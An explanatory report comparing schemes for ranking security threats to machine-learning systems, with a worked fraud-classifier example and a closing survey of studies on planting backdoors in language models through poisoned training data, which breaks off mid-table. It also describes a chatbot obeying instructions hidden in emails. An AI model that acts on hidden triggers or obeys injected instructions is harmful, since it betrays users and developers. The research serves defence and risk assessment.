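# Ranking security threats to machine learning systems by their effect on later lifecycle stages and by the controls already in place

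## What does it mean to rank threats to a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is software built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Organisations use such systems to filter spam, screen payments and read medical scans, and attackers target them as they do other software. Ranking the threats to a system means putting the possible attacks in order of urgency. The glossary of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle payment cards, defines risk ranking as classifying risks to "identify, prioritize, and address items in the order of importance".

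Ranking threats is useful because few organisations have the money or staff to deal with them all at once. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a general method for federal agencies that private firms may also use. In it, NIST says organisations need to prioritise when they lack the resources to reduce every risk within a reasonable time, and cautions that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement".

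### From data collection to monitoring

A lifecycle stage is one of five steps in making and running a model. In data collection, an organisation gathers the examples the model will learn from. In data processing, engineers clean the raw records, label them (as honest or fraudulent payments, for example) and turn them into features, the values that the model takes as inputs. For a card payment, these might be the amount, the hour and the number of orders from the same address that day. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, until its outputs fit the labels well, and the engineers test the result on examples they held back. In deployment, the organisation puts the finished model into use, often behind an interface through which other programs send inputs and receive answers. In monitoring, staff and automatic checks watch the running model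 for errors, signs of attack and drift, which occurs when live data gradually becomes different from the training data.

Monitoring leads back to the start of the lifecycle. A model trained on last spring's payments slowly gets worse as customers change their habits and criminals change their methods. The organisation retrains it on newer records, either when monitoring shows a fall in accuracy or on a schedule, and many of those records are inputs the deployed model has just processed. An input that a stranger sent on Monday can be training data on Tuesday, which is why Microsoft's guidance on assessing AI security advises organisations to treat such data as new and not to trust it implicitly.

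RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from an American research organisation, divides the process differently, into four phases (design, develop, deploy, operate), and begins earlier, with the choice of algorithms, staff and computing hardware. The links between stages matter more than the number of stages. RAND notes that attackers target different components in each phase, and one reason it gives for protecting development is to keep vulnerabilities from propagating into production. Propagation is the spread of a failure from the stage where it starts to other stages, models or systems.

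### Threats, vulnerabilities, controls and incidents

A threat is a way someone could violate a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability by learning what should stay secret, changing what should stay correct, or stopping what should keep running. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes this possible. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. An incident is an occasion when the harm occurred. Suppose a company lets anyone ask its model unlimited questions. The missing limit is the vulnerability, and copying the model by asking it a million questions is the threat. A daily quota for each user would be a control. If a competitor copies the model this way, that is an incident.

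NIST traces most vulnerabilities in information systems to controls that were never applied, or that were applied but still have a weakness. It uses "threat" more broadly than the definition above, to include floods, hardware faults and administrators' mistakes. Deliberate attacks differ from these in a way that matters for ranking, because attackers respond to what defenders do. An adversary who meets a control may wait, pick a less protected target, bring more resources or change the method of attack. NIST calls this threat shifting, and it means that a control that closes one route can make another more popular.

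Machine learning systems run on ordinary computers and are exposed to all the same attacks. They also face several families of attack specific to machine learning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) and *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describe these families in much the same way.

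Poisoning is tampering with training data or a model so that the trained model misbehaves. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, an attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program as a malware sample so that the classifier learns to flag it and customers' machines lose their protection. Evasion is crafting an input that makes the deployed model give the wrong output, without changing the model itself. Attackers often do this by altering a query a little at a time and observing the model's outputs.

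The remaining families expose confidential information. In extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters, usually by querying it, and can use the answers to train a substitute. In membership inference, the attacker learns from a model whether a particular record was in its training data, which is damaging if, say, everyone in that data was a patient at the same clinic. In inversion, the attacker reconstructs the data itself, for instance by searching for the input to which the model assigns a chosen label with the greatest confidence.

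Poisoning happens before deployment, though the harm usually appears only afterwards. Most of the other attacks require only query access to a deployed model.

### Likelihood and impact

The usual way to compare such different things is to ask how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and then to multiply:

risk = likelihood × impact

When assessors have figures for a threat's frequency and cost, the product of the two is its expected cost per year. A break-in that happens once in ten years and costs $500,000 has an expected cost of $50,000 a year, and so does a nuisance that happens fifty times a year and costs $1,000 each time. Without such figures, assessors use levels such as "low" and "high", or points that stand for those levels, and the product no longer measures dollars or events per year.

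NIST defines risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens an organisation, "typically a function of" the event's likelihood and its adverse impact. It lets each organisation choose the function and does not prescribe multiplication. As an example to adapt, it offers a table that gives a risk level for each combination of five likelihood levels and five impact levels. When the likelihood is high or very high, the risk level equals the impact level. The same is true at moderate likelihood, except that a very high impact gives a high risk and a high impact gives a moderate risk. At low likelihood, a very high impact gives a moderate risk, and impacts from low to high give a low risk. When the likelihood is very low, the risk is never above low.

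NIST's table gives impact more weight than likelihood, whereas multiplying the two weights them equally. On one of NIST's point scales, "low" is worth 2 and "very high" is worth 10, so multiplying gives 20 whichever factor is low. In the table, an event with very high impact and low likelihood is a moderate risk, while one with low impact and very high likelihood is a low risk. The risk is never rated higher than the impact, and likelihood can only lower it. Two organisations that agree on every likelihood and impact can therefore still rank their threats differently if one multiplies and the other uses the table.

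NIST divides likelihood into two parts. The first is how likely someone is to start the attack, which depends on the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. The second is how likely the attack is to do harm once started, which depends on the system's weaknesses and defences. This second part is close to what security assessors mean by feasibility, meaning how achievable an attack is given the attacker's access and the controls present. Both judgements need a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year.

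NIST again leaves open the rule for combining the two parts. An organisation may take the larger value, the smaller value or a weighted average, or it may use only one of the two. If many people will certainly try an attack but it seldom works, its likelihood is very high when the organisation takes the larger value and low when it takes the smaller. NIST insists that organisations make their rule explicit, with good reason, because the choice of rule alone can move a threat from the top of a list to the bottom.

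### Inherent risk, residual risk and compensating controls

Inherent risk is the risk a threat poses before existing controls are counted, and residual risk is what remains after they are. The *Guide* defines only residual risk, as the portion left once security measures are in place. NIST's online glossary entry *Inherent Risk* defines inherent risk as the risk an organisation would face if its managers had done nothing specific to change its severity, a definition borrowed from enterprise risk management.

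Inherent risk is hard to estimate because almost every working system has some defences, and the assessor must imagine the system without them. In a December 2025 report on enterprise risk, NIST prefers the term "current risk" because an organisation will normally have taken at least small steps to reduce risk already. Similarly, assessors following the likelihood step in the 2012 *Guide* consider planned and existing safeguards when they judge whether an attack would do harm, so a further deduction for the same safeguards would count them twice. Readers of a ranking need to know which kind of risk it uses, because a threat that ranks first by inherent risk may rank much lower by residual risk if the organisation has already spent heavily on stopping it.

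The phrase "compensating control" ordinarily means a control that an organisation uses in place of a recommended one that is missing or impractical, not just any control that offsets a threat. For the payment-card standard PCI DSS, the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* reserves compensating controls for businesses with a legitimate and documented technical or business constraint that prevents them from meeting a requirement as stated. Often the constraint is an old system that the business cannot update.

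The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and go beyond what the standard already requires for the same item. WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, an unofficial copy of the relevant appendix, gives two examples. In the first, an administrator's password crosses the network unencrypted. Complexity rules and a lockout after failed guesses do not compensate, because neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the password and the standard already requires both. In the second, a vendor has not yet issued a security update for a flaw that attackers can reach over the network. The business may put the machine on a separate network segment, allow only the necessary devices to connect to it, and monitor all traffic to the vulnerable interface. An assessor must review the arrangement every year.

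An existing firewall that the standard required lowers residual risk but is not a compensating control in this sense. The password example also shows that a ranking should give a control credit against a threat only if the control impedes that particular threat.

### An example: a shop's fraud classifier

An invented online shop runs a fraud classifier, a model that sorts orders into probably honest and probably fraudulent, and staff hold the suspicious ones for checking. A web server runs the shop's site, takes the orders and writes their details to a feature store, a database of model inputs. Outside sellers can also use the classifier through a public prediction service, which returns a fraud score for the payment details they send. Every hour, an automatic job retrains the classifier on the latest contents of the feature store, including the results of staff checks and customers' disputed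 payments, and deploys the new version. Two other models share the feature store, one that recommends products and one that forecasts how many goods customers will return.

The security team has two threats to rank. The first is evasion through the prediction service. A fraudster submits details of made-up payments, changing the amount, delivery address or time of day until some combination gets a low score, and then places a similar real order with a stolen card. This takes patience but no break-in, because the shop offers the service to the public, and it leaves the classifier unchanged.

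The other threat is poisoning through the feature store. The attacker must first gain write access to the store, perhaps by taking over the web server, and then relabel a batch of fraudulent payments as honest. At the next hourly run, the classifier learns from the false labels and may begin to let similar payments through. This attack is harder to carry out, but an attacker with write access can also alter the inputs of the other two models.

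An assessor could put the two threats in order by estimating the likelihood and impact of each, but the order may be wrong if each threat is scored by itself and as though the shop had no defences. NIST advises organisations to give a risk that is likely to set off other risks a higher priority than one that is not, though it offers no formula for how much higher. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a later NIST guide to enterprise risk management (ERM), warns that minor audit findings, if nobody deals with them, may spread through several systems and add up to a larger risk. The shop may also already limit queries to the prediction service or check new records before each retraining, and either measure would affect one threat much more than the other. The security team therefore also needs to ask what other failures each threat could cause and which existing controls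 limit it.

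## Which schemes rank these threats, and what goes into their scores?

The shop's security team can use a published scheme instead of inventing one. Schemes for ranking machine learning threats differ mainly in where their numbers come from. An assessor may estimate them, a panel of experts may set weights, researchers may collect success rates from earlier experiments, or practitioners may vote. The schemes also differ in whether they rank attacks on one system or attack techniques in general, and the two kinds of list can look alike without being comparable.

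### Ratings in words

Microsoft's risk assessment for AI systems starts with a list of recommended controls, such as collecting data only from trusted sources. The organisation rates each control by how much the business would suffer without it. It may replace a critical control with a compensating one.

The five suggested severity levels depend mostly on the model's purpose and data. The level is critical if the model handles classified data, sensitive personal data or data covered by rules such as the payment-card standard. It is also critical if a compromise would do great damage to the business or could hurt or kill someone, or if the model supports infrastructure such as water or power. The level is high if the model handles data that the organisation considers critical, or if the damage to the business would be large but contained. It is medium for models in less important business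 applications and for models whose compromise "would have implications for models deployed in production". It is low for a model outside production that holds no information about production models, and informational if the data is unclassified and comes from a vetted source.

The levels overlap. For instance, sensitive personal data and business-critical applications each appear under both critical and high. The shop's fraud classifier is clearly critical because it takes in payment details covered by the payment-card standard. Protecting a model does not lower its severity level. Differential privacy, which adds random noise so that a model reveals less about any one record, can reduce the harm from an attack, but Microsoft does not consider the model or its data less critical as a result. The severity level therefore resembles inherent risk. It also applies to the model as a whole, so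 it cannot by itself rank the shop's two threats, evasion and poisoning, which attack the same model.

Likelihood can separate them. For Microsoft it has two main components, the availability of the model (how easily an attacker can reach it) and the availability of techniques (whether usable attack methods exist). Limits on queries and separate network segments are among the controls that lower it. A starter matrix then rates five types of attack, which appear here from highest to lowest impact:

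| Attack | Impact | Likelihood | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | High | Low | Low |
| Inversion | High | Medium | Medium |
| Evasion | Medium | High | High |
| Inference | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Extraction | Low | High | High |

The matrix has no rule for combining its columns, so it does not give a single order. If low, medium and high score 1, 2 and 3, multiplying likelihood by impact gives 6 for evasion and inversion, 4 for inference, and 3 for extraction and poisoning. Exploitability has the same rating as likelihood in every row, so multiplying by it too counts one judgement twice and changes the order to evasion (18), inversion (12), extraction (9), inference (8) and poisoning (3). By impact alone, poisoning and inversion would tie for first place.

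Microsoft advises each organisation to fill in its own matrix with the help of security architects, machine learning engineers and a red team (staff who attack the organisation's systems to find weaknesses). The shop has good reason to do so, because poisoning is easier there than a likelihood of "low" suggests. Its web server can write to the feature store, and its classifier retrains every hour. If the team raises the likelihood of poisoning to medium, the product of likelihood and impact rises to 6, the same as for evasion.

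### Failure modes and averaged points

A single rating for poisoning does not show which data an attacker would tamper with, or at which stage. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts instead with the assets that each stage produces or uses. It applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that lists how each part can fail and scores each failure, often for severity, occurrence and detectability. The assessor records what each asset is supposed to do, which other assets it relies on and how it could fail, then considers how the failure would affect the rest of the system and its users.

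The failures vary with the kind of data. Raw data fail when they do not represent the domain well, and a larger dataset does not help if the selection was biased. Labelled data fail when someone deletes enough records, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Validation data, which engineers use during training to decide when to stop, are easier to corrupt because a single altered record may produce a false rise in the error and end training too early. Once the model is running, engineers also use special test cases to check its performance on important inputs, and carelessly chosen cases can trigger unnecessary retraining. The extended 2022 version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, analyses models and artefacts such as the hardware design in the same way.

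The assessor then uses STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat to software, to turn each failure into a threat. The six kinds are spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action, for example by deleting the record of it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Each kind violates one security property. For example, tampering violates integrity and spoofing violates authenticity. Labelled data need both properties, so the assessor must consider both threats.

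Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a solar-energy company's system for predicting equipment failures. An attacker could tamper with its training data by adding false records to the stream or by flipping the labels on real ones. The company's data loggers sign every record they collect, so the assessor can rule out false records. Label flipping remains a threat because the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't cover them.

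The scores are much cruder. They come from DREAD, an older system that averages an assessor's 1-to-10 ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering with the training data gets 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. Spoofing gets 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, an average of 4.0. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* adds tampering with the trained model, for example by slowing it so much that its predictions arrive out of date. This threat's ratings of 6, 4, 5, 5 and 6 average 5.2, so it ranks first. All three threats count as medium risk.

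Data tampering has the highest damage rating of the three threats but ranks second, because the average gives damage no more weight than discoverability. The average also doesn't reflect how one threat can lead to another. Mauri and Damiani note that a spoofing attack may lead to tampering, yet spoofing scores lower than tampering. They recommend DREAD only for quick preliminary assessments, because different assessors can give inconsistent ratings.

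A separate scheme for generative AI from May 2026, also called *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Likelihood is 1 for attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights. It is 5 for attacks that beginners can carry out with automated tools, such as direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the model's own. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the model's safety measures. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low.

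Under these rules, an attack with a likelihood of 1 can never score more than 5. Poisoning a model's weights is therefore always rated a low risk, however much damage it would do. NIST's example table has the same property.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested the scheme on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. An attacker could hide instructions in an email, and the chatbot would obey them. The researchers rated this threat 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a score of 20, just inside the critical band. They then stripped formatting code from the retrieved text and clearly separated it from the chatbot's instructions. The success rate of their test attacks fell from 80% to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood to 2, which reduced the score to 10. The scheme has no formula for converting a success rate into likelihood points,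 so both likelihood ratings were matters of judgement.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) calculated the severity of each attack from its attributes. They based the score on the judgments of eight experts in cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning, who compared the attributes with each other. People often find this easier than placing each attribute on a scale.

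The hierarchy of attributes has four top-level categories: the attacker model (what the attacker needs to have and know), the attack's impact, its complexity and its performance. The attacker model divides into access and knowledge, and each of these into data and models. The bottom level contains single items, such as access to the training labels or knowledge of the algorithm. One question was which is harder for an attacker to obtain, a dataset that resembles the training data or the ability to manipulate what a sensor measures, and by how much on a nine-level scale.

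This procedure is the analytic hierarchy process, a general technique for group decisions. The hierarchy saves work because experts compare only items at the same level. Comparing every pair of twenty attributes would take 190 questions, but dividing them into four groups of five takes 46, ten for each group and six to compare the groups. The process also checks whether each expert's answers are consistent. If an expert judges A to be twice as hard to obtain as B, and B three times as hard as C, then A should be about six times as hard as C. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent. The eight experts agreed strongly, and Bitton and colleagues averaged their weights and used them to calculate each attack's severity as a weighted average of its attributes.

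Extraction by queries scored highest for severity, at 8.0, followed by evasion in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions, at 7.9, and membership inference through queries, at 7.7. The poisoning techniques scored between 5.6 and 6.8. Bitton and colleagues also name a third technique among the most severe, evasion that the attacker prepares on a substitute model trained on similar data, but it scores only 7.1 in their table, below several techniques that they do not single out.

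The attacker model explains most of this order because the experts gave it the most weight. They considered access to the deployed model's file hardest to get, and access to the training data and its labels also hard. They thought similar data from elsewhere was easy to get, and knowledge of a system easier to get than access to it. Extraction and decision-only evasion need little more than the ability to send queries and a general idea of the model's task. The experts gave less weight to impact, rating information disclosure and tampering as more severe than denial of service. Poisoning therefore ranks low despite its impact, since the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

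For the shop, the closest matches are evasion with access to the model's scores, at 7.6, and poisoning aimed at chosen inputs without inside knowledge of the model, at 6.3. Evasion ranks first, as it does when one multiplies the columns of the starter matrix. It is rated below decision-only evasion, at 7.9, because it works only if the system reveals the model's scores. The shop's prediction service does reveal them, which makes a fraudster's work easier. An attacker who can see the scores can also use the decision-only technique, so the lower number does not mean the shop is safer. Each number rates a technique in general, and an assessor still has to find out which techniques a particular system allows.

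Bitton and colleagues do include some attributes of the deployment. The experts thought attacks were much harder to carry out where engineers use A/B testing, which tries a new model on a small share of live traffic before full deployment. They gave A/B testing a weight of 0.095 and data validation 0.055, compared with 0.013 for a pipeline with no such measures. The shop puts its retrained model straight into use without A/B testing, so it would get no credit for the attribute the experts rated highest.

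### Feasibility, success rates and impact

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks the attacks that one kind of attacker could make on one system, and replaces part of the expert judgement with results from published experiments. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire with three parts. The first describes the system, including its task, data and type of model. The second covers conditions that make attacks easier or harder for the chosen attacker, and the third covers how serious various kinds of harm would be. FRAME converts the answers in the second and third parts to numbers from 0 to 1. A prepared map links each attack to the conditions it needs (its feasibility factors) and to the harms it can cause.

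To find the feasibility of an attack, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the factors it needs:

feasibility = factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor n

Feasibility is the product of the scores for the conditions an attack needs, so an attack that needs two conditions, each scored 0.8, has a feasibility of 0.64, and one that needs six has a feasibility of 0.26. A single score of zero makes the feasibility zero, which is sensible if the attack cannot work without that condition. FRAME calculates feasibility separately for digital attacks, such as sending inputs through an interface, and physical ones, such as altering a traffic sign.

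The products can differ by factors of hundreds, so FRAME takes their logarithms and rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

normalised feasibility = (log(feasibility + ε) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and "lowest" and "highest" are the logarithm's extreme values among the listed attacks. The least feasible attack always gets 0 and the most feasible always gets 1, however easy or hard they are. If a new control halved the feasibility of every attack, the normalised values would hardly change. They compare attacks on one system with each other, so they are a poor guide to how well the system as a whole is protected.

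The next input to the score is the attack's success rate. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to build a database of attacks from papers published since 2010. They checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. FRAME looks for experiments that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes a weighted average, in which closer matches count for more. For example, if the success rate were 90% among close matches (weight 3) and 60% in a wider group (weight 1), the estimate would be 82.5%.

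The estimates are probably better for some systems than for others. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers in the database, and attacks on availability for only 4% of the records, so an assessor of a fraud classifier may often have to rely on distant matches. A success rate in an experiment also does not measure how often anyone attempts the attack outside the laboratory. FRAME multiplies normalised feasibility by the success rate and calls the result likelihood, but this covers only the second of NIST's two parts, the chance that an attack does harm once someone has started it. If an attack can be either digital or physical, FRAME combines the two likelihoods as the chance that at least one succeeds:

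overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

The final score is ten times the overall likelihood times the impact, with a ceiling of 10. The formula for impact contains an error. The August 2025 text prints it as

impact = (1 − severity 1) × (1 − severity 2) × … × (1 − severity n)

and states that impact increases with the number of harms and with their severity. The printed formula does the opposite. One harm with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, and two such harms give 0.01. A harmless attack would get the maximum impact of 1. Subtracting the whole product from 1 would fit the description, and it would match the way FRAME combines digital and physical likelihoods, so this is probably the intended formula.

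The difference can reverse a ranking, as in this example with invented figures for the shop. Evasion is the most feasible attack, with a product of 0.5. Poisoning has a product of 0.05, and the least feasible attack has 0.005. Evasion and poisoning both have a success rate of 80%. Evasion causes wrong results for particular payments, a harm with a severity of 0.4. Poisoning causes the same harm and also makes the classifier unreliable in general, a harm with a severity of 0.9.

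| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Normalised feasibility | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Impact, as the text describes it | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Score | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Impact, by the printed formula | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Score | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Poisoning ranks first by a small margin if impact is calculated as the text describes, but the printed formula puts evasion first and brings poisoning's score close to zero. In the table, the logarithm reduces a tenfold gap in feasibility to a twofold one, and without it poisoning could not have ranked first.

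Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six working systems, including a model that scores product reviews on a shopping site and so determines which ones customers see first. The attacker in this case poses as a buyer and can post reviews. The two highest-scoring attacks were forms of evasion. One was posting variations of a review and watching where they appear on the page (5.984), and the other was preparing reviews on a substitute model (5.593). Next came two attacks that slow the system down (2.849 and 2.737), then extraction of the model (2.682). These scores come from the paper's text because its figure attaches them to the wrong attacks.

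The order fits the owners' stated priorities for the system. They worried most about manipulated reviews, which would damage the site's credibility, and less about delays, which users or administrators would soon notice. This is another reason to think that the printed impact formula is a mistake and not the one used to calculate the published scores. Three outside experts who reviewed the results suggested also asking how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring is more likely to detect an attack that needs many.

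For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues propose scoring each model separately and merging the results into one list. The shop could do this with its fraud, recommendation and returns models, but the normalisation would give the most feasible attack on each model a value of 1, even if one model is far better protected than another. The merged list would also show corruption of the shared feature store as three separate risks, although one attack could harm all three models at once.

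### Votes and incident counts

The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks broad categories of risk for applications built on large language models, but does not score individual systems. Its publisher, OWASP, is a non-profit that produces guidance on software security. OWASP (2024) decided the 2025 list through brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from practitioners.

The 2026 edition, which appeared on August 3, also uses incident data. According to the software company Respan, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. It gave the incident data a quarter of the weight and the community's vote three quarters.

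These weights limit how much the incidents can change the ranking. If each category gets a value between 0 and 1 from the vote and another from the incident record, the incident record can add at most 0.25 to a category's total. A category that leads another by more than 1/3 in the vote will therefore stay ahead regardless of the incident record. Incidents can reverse a smaller lead. For example, a category with 0.6 in the vote and 0.2 in the incident record has a total of 0.5, while one with 0.4 and 1 has a total of 0.55.

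Prompt injection is still first on OWASP's list and the disclosure of sensitive information second, but the other eight categories changed places. Respan reports that excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it should have, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources, rose from tenth to sixth, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly. Expert votes and incident data disagreed in some places, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, quotes the list's creators as saying they learned more from those disagreements than from the agreements.

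Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, have a separate list with categories such as goal hijacking and rogue agents. Real Python's reference article *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates the agent list to December 2025 and gives its numbering as ASI01 to ASI10. That was eight months before the language-model list first used incident data, so the agent list's numbers may not come from the same formula.

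Neither list would help the shop much. Its classifier is not a language model, and an industry-wide ranking of categories cannot account for a web server that writes to a feature store.

### Propagation and existing controls

Most of these schemes give some credit for existing controls, but few adjust the score for the later effects of a failure. Some newer schemes for language models do. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) covers systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. Its default score is a weighted sum of four factors adapted from DREAD, multiplied by 1.15 for attacks that spread through a chain of tools. This would raise a base score of 6.5 out of 10, a medium risk, to about 7.5, a high risk.

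*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) assesses language-model systems in healthcare using attack–defence trees, which show the steps toward an attacker's goal and the defences against them. It combines the exploitability of the steps along each path and represents a defence by changing the scores of particular steps. Bitton and colleagues also put their severity scores into attack graphs, which show how one step makes the next possible.

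At the other extreme, a scheme can score controls without ranking threats. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) weights each control by how much it protects a given asset, multiplies the weight by how well the organisation has implemented the control, from 0 to 1, and adds up the results. In one example, two controls protect an asset's confidentiality, with weights of 0.17 and 0.83. If the first were fully in place and the second half in place, the asset's protection score would be about 0.59. This could show the shop where its defences are weak, but not whether evasion or poisoning is the more urgent threat.

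The table compares the schemes by what enters the final rating or score.

| Scheme | Propagation | Existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Partly: one severity criterion concerns effects on production models | Yes, by judgement, in the likelihood |
| Mauri and Damiani | No: the analysis considers it, but the average does not | Partly: assessors cross out blocked routes before scoring |
| Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | No | Yes: assessors rate the threat again after adding defences |
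| Bitton and colleagues, severity score | No | Partly, as attributes of the deployment |
| Shapira and colleagues | No | Yes, in the feasibility factors |
| OWASP, 2026 language-model list | No | No |
| *MCPThreatHive* | Yes, through a multiplier for chained attacks | Weakly: threats that are hard to observe score higher |
| *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* | Partly, as steps toward an attacker's goal | Yes, as changes to the scores of steps |
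| Breier and colleagues | No | Yes, but without ranking threats |

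## How far do failures in data and training spread to later stages?

Most ranking schemes do not score how far a failure spreads to later stages. How much this omission matters depends on how often failures in data and training persist until a model reaches its users. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, by planting an easily recognised fault early in training, such as answering in the wrong language, and measuring how often it appears at the end.

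A failure can spread forward through the later stages of the same model's life, sideways to other models that share its data or its base model (a trained model that developers adapt for different purposes), and backward when a deployed model's outputs return as training data. Poisoning through the shop's feature store could spread in all three directions. It could affect the fraud classifier and the two other models that share the store, and the fraudulent payments that the classifier let through would soon come back as new records.

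### Accidents that surface late

Failures can spread without an attacker. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners working in high-stakes fields, such as health and conservation, in India, East and West African countries and the United States. The researchers used the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm later. According to the summary *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project. The cascades began early, when teams defined and collected the data, and were hard to see.

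One reason may be the division of labour. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* points out that data work often involves several teams and gets the lowest priority, so the people who introduce an error may never see its effects. The interviews show that late failures were common in these projects, but not what share of data errors grow into cascades, because interviewees could not report errors that disappeared unnoticed.

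*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a controlled experiment on language models, also found that the mix of text in a model's early training still affected its behaviour after later training. Further training on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code left the models about as misaligned (prone to act against their developers' intentions) as before.

### How much poisoned data is enough

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers may use examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), comparisons of better and worse answers (preference training) or rewards for success at tasks (reinforcement learning). Outsiders can add text to the web far more easily than to post-training data, which companies usually curate.

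Large models would be hard to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of their pretraining text, because they train on so much of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger is called a backdoor.

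The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, in fine-tuning, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German on a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

An assessor therefore should not lower the likelihood of poisoning just because the dataset is large. But Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, so their main experiment shows how easily poisoning can implant a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would remain after post-training.

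### What later training removes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned pre-training data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four faults they planted still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish when triggered, repeating private instructions when triggered, and favouring a chosen product or false fact in comparisons. The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

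The fourth fault, obeying harmful requests when a trigger appears, did not measurably survive. Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse such requests but does not address gibberish, which may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models may have been too weak to learn the more complex behaviour.

Souly and colleagues also found that later training can remove a backdoor. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened one that made a model switch from English to German. In a fine-tuning test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with all the poisoned examples at the start, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 such examples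 nearly eliminated the backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, while a company unaware of an attack would choose the right examples only by chance.

The strongest evidence of persistence comes from agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set and turned the resulting models into agents that run commands on a computer. All the post-training was clean. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. These are the success rates at the end for the more effective of two poison designs:

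| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

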